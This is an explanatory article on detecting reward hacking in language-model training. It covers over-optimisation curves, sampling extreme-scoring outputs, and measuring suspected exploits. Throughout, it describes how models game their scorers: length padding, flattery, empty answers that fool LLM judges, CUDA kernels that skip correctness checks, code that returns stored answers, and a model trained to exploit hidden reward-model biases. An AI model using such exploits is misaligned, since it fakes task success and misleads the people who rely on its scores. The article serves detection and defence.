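# Detecting reward hacking in practice: reading extreme-scoring outputs and testing on held-out evaluations

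## What reward hacking is and why the reward curve cannot reveal it

Reward hacking happens when a model in training raises its score without improving its work. Language models can do this because developers cannot write down what they want from an answer in a form that a computer can maximise, so they train on a measurable substitute that does not fully capture it. The problem is older than language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a program from 2016 that learned to play a racing video game and reached a high score without completing the course. The failure is harder to see in language models, because an answer with an undeserved score can look like a good one. The reward curve that developers watch during training rises whether the model is improving or reward hacking.

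### The training loop and the source of the score

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In each round, the training program picks a prompt, such as a request to summarise an article, and the model writes one or more outputs. A scorer gives each output a number. The program then updates the model's weights slightly to make outputs that scored better than expected more probable and the rest less probable. This process repeats many times, and the reward curve plots the average score against the number of updates.

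Researchers call the model in this loop the policy, because it amounts to a rule for producing an output from a prompt. The number is the proxy reward, which stands in for intended quality, meaning whatever the designers actually want from the output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scorers by whether the judgement comes from people, another AI model, or a program.

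The policy learns human preferences through a reward model. Annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train the reward model on many such choices to give each output a number r, so that the probability of a person choosing output 1 over output 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so a gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model can also learn accidental patterns in the annotators' choices. If they mostly chose the longer answer, length will earn reward by itself, whatever the extra words contain. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives length and style as typical shortcuts of this sort.

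For open-ended tasks, developers often have a language model judge outputs against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method in which developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, the judge grades each criterion, and the reward is the weighted fraction satisfied. The policy can then learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of the annotators'. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models misled the rubric grader by writing verbose evaluations of their own answers.

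In mathematics and programming, a program can score outputs by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on the code. This check may well be exact, but it covers only the result. A lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same reward as a sound proof if both end in the same number. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes such a reward as underspecified because the designers also wanted complete and sound reasoning, which the program does not check.

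*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling these mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking. This seems right, because a policy that pads its summaries needs a quite different remedy from one that tampers with the machine running its tests. The mechanisms do share a structure, which a short equation describes.

### What the score is made of

Take one output and write its score as a sum:

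score = intended quality + bias + noise

The error in a reward score can be split into bias and noise. Bias is the part that depends on something in the output, such as its length, a confident tone, or a sentence declaring that all criteria have been met. Noise is the part that follows no pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this decomposition for rubric judges. Huang and colleagues use a version for reward models in which the bias depends on a single measurable feature of the output, such as its length.

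Suppose one summary deserves a 6 but gets an extra 1.5 for its length and loses 0.2 to noise, so it scores 7.3. A plainer summary deserves a 7, gets nothing extra for length and gains 0.1 from noise, so it scores 7.1. Because the worse summary scores higher, the next update makes summaries like it more probable. The noise varies from one output to the next, so its effects largely cancel over many updates. The bonus for length favours longer summaries in every batch, so a policy can learn to write them.

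A bias that adds the same amount to every output does no harm here, because it doesn't change how the outputs rank. The harmful part is whatever the policy can increase by writing differently. *Rubric Dropout* uses this to distinguish a lenient judge from a hacked one. A merely lenient judge would shift the curve of true quality by a constant, but could not make it fall while the reward rises.

Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward that comes from the bias term, without the policy doing the intended task better. An exploit is one pattern that collects such reward, like the padding above. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while intended quality falls. Papers define reward hacking differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the true objective falls, whereas *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*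 (2025), from OpenAI, counts any case where a model exploits a flaw to get reward without learning the behaviour that the reward was meant to encourage. The wider sense is more useful in practice, since an exploit that leaves quality flat has still used up training and will mislead whoever reads the score. In real runs, quality presumably rises a little while bias rises a lot, and no definition classifies such cases cleanly.

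Many bad outputs are not reward hacking. If a policy gets a hard sum wrong and receives a low score, the policy lacks the ability and the score is correct. If a scorer overrates one odd answer, that is an ordinary error, and it becomes reward hacking only when it causes training to make that kind of answer more common. Overfitting is also different from reward hacking, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on fresh ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model's gains in proxy reward carry over to fresh prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

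### How far a policy has moved

To study any of this, researchers need a scale for how hard they have pushed on the score. The usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the trained policy and the model from which it started:

KL = average of log( p_new(output) / p_start(output) ), over outputs drawn from the new policy

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two models behave identically. At 20 nats, a typical output of the new policy is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as it was at the start. Over an answer of 200 tokens (the word-pieces in which language models write), that is a factor of only about 1.1 per token.

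Developers also use the KL divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point. They maximise the reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues explain that a reward model is most accurate on text like its training data, so its scores can be trusted while the policy stays near its start.

There is also a way to push on a score without any training. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The kept outputs follow a new distribution, and its distance from the original has a standard formula:

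KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula from ranks alone, let u be the fraction of all possible outputs that score below the winner. Without selection, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and selection changes its density to n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the distance, which grows slowly with n, from 1.4 nats at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is usually true for long free-form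 answers but not for one-word answers.

### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the foundational study measuring over-optimisation. Tracking intended quality throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy alone, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

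The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit it:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the rate of real improvement early on, and b is the rate at which further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a real prediction. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very near the start.

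For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the slope of the second curve is zero where log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, which gives d ≈ 4.5 and a KL of about 20. The table uses a straight line of slope 1 for the proxy score. This is a simplification, because Gao and colleagues saw proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d but found no formula that fitted them well.

| d | KL (nats) | True score | Proxy score (illustrative) |
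|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.0 | 12.2 |

At d = 10 the policy's true score is less than half of its peak, and by d = 12.2 it has fallen back to its starting value. Someone who could see only the last column would have no reason to stop.

Average scores change smoothly as n grows, but scores on a single prompt can jump around, so one prompt is little evidence for or against reward hacking. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n winners for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the winner is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it is a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rises to 0.90 while the gold score falls to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it is a pothole, and the gold score is back up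 to 0.55.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores held up better. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Making the policy larger hardly moved the point at which the gold score peaked. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect, so a KL of 20 under one method is not comparable to a KL of 20 under the other.

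Gao and colleagues concede that their design, which uses a gold model in place of people, leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. That gap would presumably make the problem worse. The same pattern has since appeared with other scorers. *Rubric Dropout* reports that, with a rubric judge, the training score keeps improving while the score from a gold judge, which costs twenty times as much to run, rises and then declines. Lambert recounts that Anthropic measured the effect with a second reward model trained on the other half of its preference data.

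Why does the true score fall, when it could simply level off? Noise is not enough to explain it, at least not noise of the ordinary kind. If quality and noise are independent and both follow the bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that the expected real gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the reward model's error has the same variance as true quality, half of every apparent gain is real, so the gold score would keep rising. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but a policy can push length well past the point where this holds.

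Kwa and colleagues show that if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more likely than under an exponential distribution, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and be no more useful than it. The KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this, would be close to zero. The open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but this is only partly reassuring. Their guarantee of real gains with light tails also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think that assumption fails in practice.

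### How much real gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from theory and test it in new experiments of their own. With M comparisons in the reward model's training data and a KL budget of K, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

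√( min(log M, K) )

In their mathematical model, a policy can improve only by choosing better outputs. Its gain is limited by how far it may move from its start (K) or by how much the comparisons reveal about which outputs are better (roughly log M), whichever is smaller. While K is smaller, the gain grows with √K, which corresponds to the straight early part of the curves of Gao and colleagues. Once K passes log M, give or take a constant, the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, and moving further adds no real gain. The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

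The data-side experiments used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M did about as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The experiments used no human preferences, and they selected or reweighted outputs that a fixed model had already written instead of training a policy.

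Even if the exact form is open, the slow growth is hard to dispute. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The KL budget should therefore depend on how much preference data the reward model was trained on, and a reward that is still climbing long after the budget has passed log M is suspect. This comparison can't provide a fixed alarm threshold, because the formula has a hidden constant for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

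### Why a rising curve fits both stories

Averaging over a large batch removes most of the noise, so the reward curve shows average quality plus average bias. A gain of 1 point could mean that quality rose by 1.2 and bias fell by 0.2, or that quality fell by 0.3 and bias rose by 1.3. The curve would look the same in both cases. Larger batches only measure the sum more precisely, and scoring fresh prompts with the same scorer does not help because the exploit works on those too. Bias cannot be observed separately except in experiments that plant a known bias. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that the true reward of an individual output is normally unavailable.

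On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse nearly anything they told it, a public example of reward hacking. According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert reviews, the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that signal overpowered the others. Training metrics and offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery before release. It began rolling back the update three days later.

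Two practical checks can reveal reward hacking that the reward curve does not show. The first is to read the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs. Selecting for high scores also selects for outputs the scorer overrates, so exploits such as padding or flattery should be over-represented at the top, where a reader may recognise them. The bottom may contain good answers that the scorer underrates. The second check is to run evaluations that were not used in training or in choosing between versions of the model. Training has not pushed the policy to exploit flaws particular to these evaluations, so if the reward rises while their results stay flat or fall, the policy has most likely learned to exploit the scorer instead of doing the task better.

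## Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs

A training run can produce millions of outputs, but a person can read perhaps a hundred carefully in one session, so what they find depends mostly on which outputs they read. A random sample would show how the policy usually writes, but it would probably miss an exploit that has only begun to spread. Developers should therefore read far more of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs than a random sample would include, and keep some random outputs for comparison.

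### Logging and sampling

For every output, the training program should save the training step, the prompt, the full text and the score. If the score is a sum of parts, such as a reward model's number plus a bonus for correct formatting, the program should log each part separately, because an exploit may raise only one of them. In coding tasks, the full text includes the commands the policy ran and the files it changed. Developers should also run the baseline checkpoint (the model saved before training) on the same prompts and score its outputs the same way.

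The reader's sample comes from five places:

- The highest scores. It helps to rank outputs within one type of prompt, because a single ranking over all prompts mostly picks out prompts on which high scores are easy.
- The lowest scores, ranked in the same way.
- The largest gains over the baseline checkpoint on the same prompt.
- The largest disagreements between two scorers, after subtracting each scorer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that the numbers are comparable.
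- A random draw from all outputs.

A set of 100 might include 30 outputs from the top, 20 from the largest gains, 15 from the bottom, 15 from the disagreements, and 20 chosen at random. Including all five groups matters more than the exact split.

The second scorer could be a reward model trained on different preference data or, for code, a stricter set of tests. The two scorers can disagree even when there is no exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems that each have one deliberately flawed checker and one secure one. Many of the solutions that passed only the flawed checker were honest attempts with bugs that its tests missed. Someone has to read the code to distinguish these from exploits.

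Before reading starts, a colleague or a script should shuffle the outputs and remove the scores. A reader who knows that an answer scored in the top 1% will tend to look for reasons it deserved the score. The reader gives each output a quick grade, notes anything odd, and only then sees the scores. Outputs with a poor grade and a high score are the main candidates for reward hacking.

The reader should also compare outputs from early and late checkpoints on the same prompts, side by side and without labels. A habit that appears in all the late outputs soon looks normal, so someone who reads only those can easily miss the change.

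The reader lists each suspected pattern with a few examples, the earliest step at which it appears, and a definition that another person could apply. "The last paragraph claims that the answer meets every requirement" is a usable definition, whereas "sounds like a salesman" is hard to count. The entries are hypotheses, because some coincidences will look like patterns in a set chosen for its extreme scores. Estimating how common a pattern is therefore requires a fresh sample.

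### Why exploits gather at the top

Exploits gather at the top because the scorer overrates the outputs that contain them. If a fraction p of all outputs contains an exploit, then its share of the top slice is

share of top slice = p × P(top | exploit) / P(top)

If outputs with an exploit are 20 times as likely as the average output to reach the highest-scoring slice, an exploit found in 1% of all outputs appears in 20% of that slice.

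The table shows how large the undeserved bonus has to be for that, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, 1% of outputs contain the exploit, and the exploit raises their scores by a fixed amount. The last column gives the number of outputs a reader must draw from the top 1% to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit.

| Net bonus (standard deviations) | Exploit's share of the top 1% | Outputs to read |
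|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 | 9% | 33 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 15 |
| 2 | 32% | 8 |
| 3 | 63% | 4 |

The bonus is the exploit's net effect on the score, after any deduction for lower quality. If padding adds 2 standard deviations but the scorer also deducts 1 because the padded answer is worse, the exploit is only mildly concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

Reading the highest-scoring outputs helps much less when the score has only two values. Suppose a grader gives 1 to outputs that pass all tests and 0 to the rest, and 30% of outputs pass. The top-scoring group is then that whole 30%, and an exploit in 1% of all outputs makes up only 3.3% of the group. Developers need another way to choose which passing outputs to read, such as picking the shortest programs or those that solve problems the baseline checkpoint never solved.

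An exploit that appears in nearly every output won't distinguish the highest-scoring outputs from the lowest-scoring ones. If 95% of outputs open with the same flattering sentence, that sentence will appear at the top, middle and bottom of the score range. Only a comparison with outputs from the baseline checkpoint will show that training introduced it.

### How many outputs to read

If an exploit makes up a fraction q of the pool that the reader draws from, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent outputs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

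n = log 0.05 / log(1 − q)

If an exploit appears in 1% of outputs, a reader must sample 299 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 20% of the highest-scoring outputs, a random sample of 14 from that group is enough. The main argument for reading extremes is that 14 outputs take less than an hour to read, while 299 take days.

The same equation gives an upper bound on the rate when a reader finds nothing. For small q, log(1 − q) is close to −q, and log 0.05 is close to −3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean random outputs, the rate is probably below 1%. If the 20 random outputs in the sample above were all clean, they would only rule out rates over about 14%.

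The bound holds only for the random part of the sample. Finding no exploits in the top slice is reassuring, but it doesn't bound the exploit rate for the whole run. The outputs also have to be independent, so 300 outputs from 30 prompts provide less evidence than 300 from 300 prompts. Above all, the bound assumes that the reader recognises the exploit on sight. If the reader recognises it only half the time, the bound becomes 6/n.

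Reading random outputs is no longer useful when an exploit is very rare. Confirming that its rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean outputs, which is too many to read. At that rate, a run of a million outputs could still contain ten examples, and each would earn reward. Reading a narrower top slice helps if the exploit adds a large bonus to the score. With a bonus of 5 standard deviations, about nine of the ten examples would land in the top 100 of the million, but with a bonus of 1, probably none would.

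Could a cleverer sampling method find rare exploits sooner? EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested one based on importance sampling. The idea is to steer a model towards exploits so that they become common, and then to correct for the steering. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploiting solutions and had the copy write out its reasoning. They used the first words of that reasoning to start off the original model, and checked whether an exploit followed. Each exploit then counted with a weight of

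P(original model writes these opening words) / P(copy writes these opening words)

so an exploit that followed a very unnatural opening added almost nothing to the estimate.

The test used GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, on coding problems with flawed checkers. At the first checkpoint, direct sampling found two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, and the estimated rate was about 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 3 in a billion. Its estimates stayed two to five orders of magnitude too low through the early checkpoints and became roughly right only when exploits were already easy to find by direct sampling.

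Most early exploits did not follow from a stated plan to cheat. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 62.5% came with reasoning that contained no word like "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, the figure was 16.7% of 192 exploits. A search for such words would therefore have missed most exploits early in training, when finding them was most useful.

The trend in the estimates predicted which exploit types would become common better than their level did. The slope over the first two or three checkpoints perfectly separated the types that later became common from those that didn't. EleutherAI calls this inconclusive because the comparison was mainly between a model trained on exploits and models trained on other material, and because the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For now, the method might give an early warning, but a low estimate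 is not evidence that a training run is free of reward hacking.

### Probing the scorer before training

Developers can do much of this reading before the run starts, when a flaw in the scorer is easier to fix. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling with a large n. Developers take perhaps 50 prompts, draw 1,000 outputs for each from the baseline checkpoint, and score all 50,000. For each prompt, they read only the highest-scoring output, the lowest-scoring output and one from the middle, or 150 outputs in total.

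If the baseline model produces an exploit on a prompt at least 0.3% of the time, 1,000 outputs have at least a 95% chance of including it, by the arithmetic above. Whether the exploit then scores highest depends on how much it raises the score. The highest-scoring output on a single prompt can also be a fluke, as the riddle answers in Gao and colleagues' experiment showed, so a reader should look for features that many of the highest-scoring outputs share. Best-of-n can't find exploits that the baseline model almost never writes, but reinforcement learning may find them later.

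Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) probed reward models more exhaustively in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten open reward models, with vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then sorted the answers by score.

Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One put forms of "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with the obscure word "sonder", and put slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Its second-lowest token out of about 128,000 was "homosexuals", below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected training examples, so the reward model learned to mark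 down the words themselves. A policy trained on such a score could learn to avoid mentioning these groups, and someone reading only high-scoring outputs would have trouble noticing the omission.

Scoring the same answers against an opposite question can also help find exploits. When Christian and colleagues changed "greatest" in their prompt to "best" and then to "worst", most tokens that scored well on one of these two prompts scored badly on the other. A few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Such answers are good candidates for exploits because their scores can't depend much on what the question asked. The researchers also found that most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common words. One-word answers are very different from what a policy normally writes, though, so these rankings are better for suggesting possible exploits than for predicting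 what a policy will do.

A language-model judge needs a different probe, which is to send it answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) adopted this test in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run failed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each output with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During the run, the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. Those curves showed that something had changed but didn't identify it. Reading the outputs showed that the policy was writing only opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and that the judge was marking them correct.

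Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. Claude 4 accepted it 0.5% of the time, and accepted no empty answer more than 4.1% of the time on that set. Judges trained specially for grading were usually fooled less often, but one of them accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics set. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 additional examples that contained only an opening phrase, all labelled incorrect, reduced the error to nearly zero. These judges are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the test takes so little effort that there is hardly a reason to skip it.

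### What the lowest scores reveal

Most low-scoring outputs are bad, and a reader can get through them quickly. The interesting ones are good answers that received low scores. Training pushes the policy away from such answers, and the reward curve does not show this.

The clearest public example comes from an evaluation, SWE-bench Verified, which is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. To solve a problem, a model must change the code so that it passes every test, without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the ones they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The same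 thing would happen if tests like these were used as a reward.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. That name appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things the description did not specify. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

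The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the rate among the remaining problems is presumably lower. The audit found these flaws even though three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove flaws of this kind. The later audit used more reviewers, which must explain part of the difference, but a failed solution also gives a reviewer something to check a test against, which a problem description alone does not. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, by running model attempts and records of their failures through an automated pipeline.

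If developers used such tests as a reward, a policy that fixed the bug under its own function name would score 0, and only guessing the hidden name would be rewarded. Unexpected successes deserve as much reading as unexpected failures. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. The model had evidently learned about the real fix in training.

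### Exploits that came to light through reading

The practice goes back to early work on training from human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a paper on training language models to summarise Reddit posts, describes a problem in an earlier project that used a similar method. The labellers in that project preferred summaries that copied passages from the source, and the policy learned to copy heavily. The labellers rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Having more labellers of the same kind read the summaries would not have exposed the problem, so the reader should be someone who knows what the designers want.

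Stiennon and colleagues instructed their own labellers much more closely, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. They also added a KL penalty and examined how quality changed as they optimised harder against one reward model, the question that Gao and colleagues later took up. The new summaries were longer, which was an obvious reason for suspicion. After a correction for length, the share that people preferred to the human-written reference fell by about 5 points but stayed near 65%. A reader would have been right to note the extra length, but it did not mean that the gain was fake.

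In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics chips. An evolutionary search kept the fastest ones. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), but outsiders could not reproduce them. Lange and his co-workers at Sakana had released all the discovered kernels with their report. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) recounts that a Twitter user read them and noticed that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the check for correct results. Sakana acknowledged the exploit. Selecting programs by score was enough to bring the exploit to the top, even though the search did not train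 a policy on those programs.

A simple calculation can identify such kernels for reading. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for this kind of program, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so no legitimate kernel can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. The lab also lists kernels that do nothing and still pass because the checker reads their output from memory that already holds the correct result. Even with every automated check in place, the lab strongly recommends inspecting high-scoring outputs by hand, because new exploits kept appearing after it patched the known ones. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) responded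 with a new benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

An expert who opens the file will easily spot a do-nothing kernel, but some patterns only become visible across many outputs. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on situations in which the model knows something sensitive that an honest reply would disclose. They used a lie detector based on the model's internal activity to choose which replies went to a more careful labeller. After training, nearly all replies from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began with "Unfortunately", continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However".

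Any one of those replies would look fine, because "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin bad news. The pattern is visible only across many replies, and in this study a language model found it by reading them in batches. A person can do something similar by listing the first ten words of each of 50 outputs in a column and sorting the column alphabetically.

Many of the "Unfortunately" replies were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the policy had learned a stylistic shortcut that earns high reward whatever the content. If so, the opening is an exploit, but marking every templated reply as a failure would reject truthful answers, so the reader has to grade the template and the truth of the reply separately. Larger models in the same study had milder habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information.

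### What to look for, and what reading misses

The cases above and EleutherAI's catalogue of coding exploits suggest a working checklist:

- the same opening, closing or structure in many outputs, including answers to unrelated prompts
- outputs that have become much longer, or have shrunk to almost nothing
- statements about the answer's own quality, such as a claim that it satisfies all the criteria
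- praise for the user or agreement with everything the user says, as in the GPT-4o release
- long passages copied from the prompt or the source
- odd punctuation, repeated words, or a sudden change of language
- subjects, words or groups of people that the policy has stopped mentioning
- code that returns stored answers, reads the expected results from a file or from memory, supplies its own tests, skips tests, or ends early with a signal of success
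- code that looks like real work but that the program never calls
- results that are too good for the hardware, the problem or the baseline checkpoint

Going through such a list works best for exploits that somebody has seen before. An exploit that depends on the subject of the prompt is easy to miss, even when it is visible in the output. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model with exploits of this kind. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models have 52 peculiar biases, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate did not belong and named Python variables in a style that Python programmers normally avoid. It also exploited the five biases that training had never rewarded.

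If 2% of prompts ask for a recipe, a random sample of 300 outputs contains about six recipes, and a reader would hardly notice a little chocolate in some of them. Sorting outputs by type of prompt before reading would help. Even then, the reader might see several strange patterns without guessing what connects them.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and its training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The game involved only four teams and a model trained to conceal its objective, so it can't show how often reading outputs fails in ordinary runs. The successful teams all found the objective through the training data, where the invented documents stated the biases outright, as real training data rarely will.

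Reading also fails when the reader can't judge the answer. A false date in a fluent biography looks just like a true one, and a specialist may need an afternoon to find the flaw in a proof. If a policy has learned to write errors that convinced the original annotators, those errors will probably also convince a reader with the same knowledge and time.

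## Measuring a suspected exploit, with length as the main example

After noticing a suspicious pattern in the outputs, developers can measure how common it is and test whether training made it more common and whether the scorer rewards it. For example, if many outputs end with a sentence declaring that the answer meets every requirement, developers can count these endings, then delete them from a sample of outputs and see how far the scores fall.

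### Counting the pattern

Counting requires a detector, a rule that returns yes or no for any output. A text search is enough for a fixed phrase. If the pattern has many wordings, developers can ask a language model whether each output fits the definition. A detector should ignore ordinary uses of the pattern. For example, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule for finding answers that a policy has forced into a three-part layout. The rule checks for signs such as exactly three section headers, but skips plain lists of three items because many tasks call for them.

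Developers should check the detector against labels from people who see neither the score nor the training step. In the same study, five of the researchers labelled a pattern as absent, weak, or a stable habit in each of 120 outputs. Any two of them chose the same label 85% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Much lower agreement would suggest that the pattern is defined too vaguely to be counted.

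The labels also reveal how often the detector is wrong, and developers can use this to correct its count:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other outputs that it flags. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, a flagged rate of 50% means a true rate of 54%, so the correction hardly matters, but a flagged rate of 5% means a true rate of only 2.3%. The correction matters most early in a run, when the exploit is rare.

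Developers then run the detector on three sets of outputs. Invented figures for the closing sentence might look like this:

| Outputs | Share with the pattern |
|---|---|
| Baseline checkpoint, all outputs | 2% |
| Current checkpoint, all outputs | 10% |
| Current checkpoint, top 1% by score | 40% |

The rise from 2% to 10% shows that the pattern spread during training. The enrichment is the ratio of 40% to 10%, so an output with the pattern is four times as likely as the average output to reach the top 1%. The sample has to be large enough to measure the smallest group. Among 20,000 outputs, the top 1% contains 200, so the 40% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the overall share, so once 80% of outputs contain the pattern, the ratio is at most 1.25.

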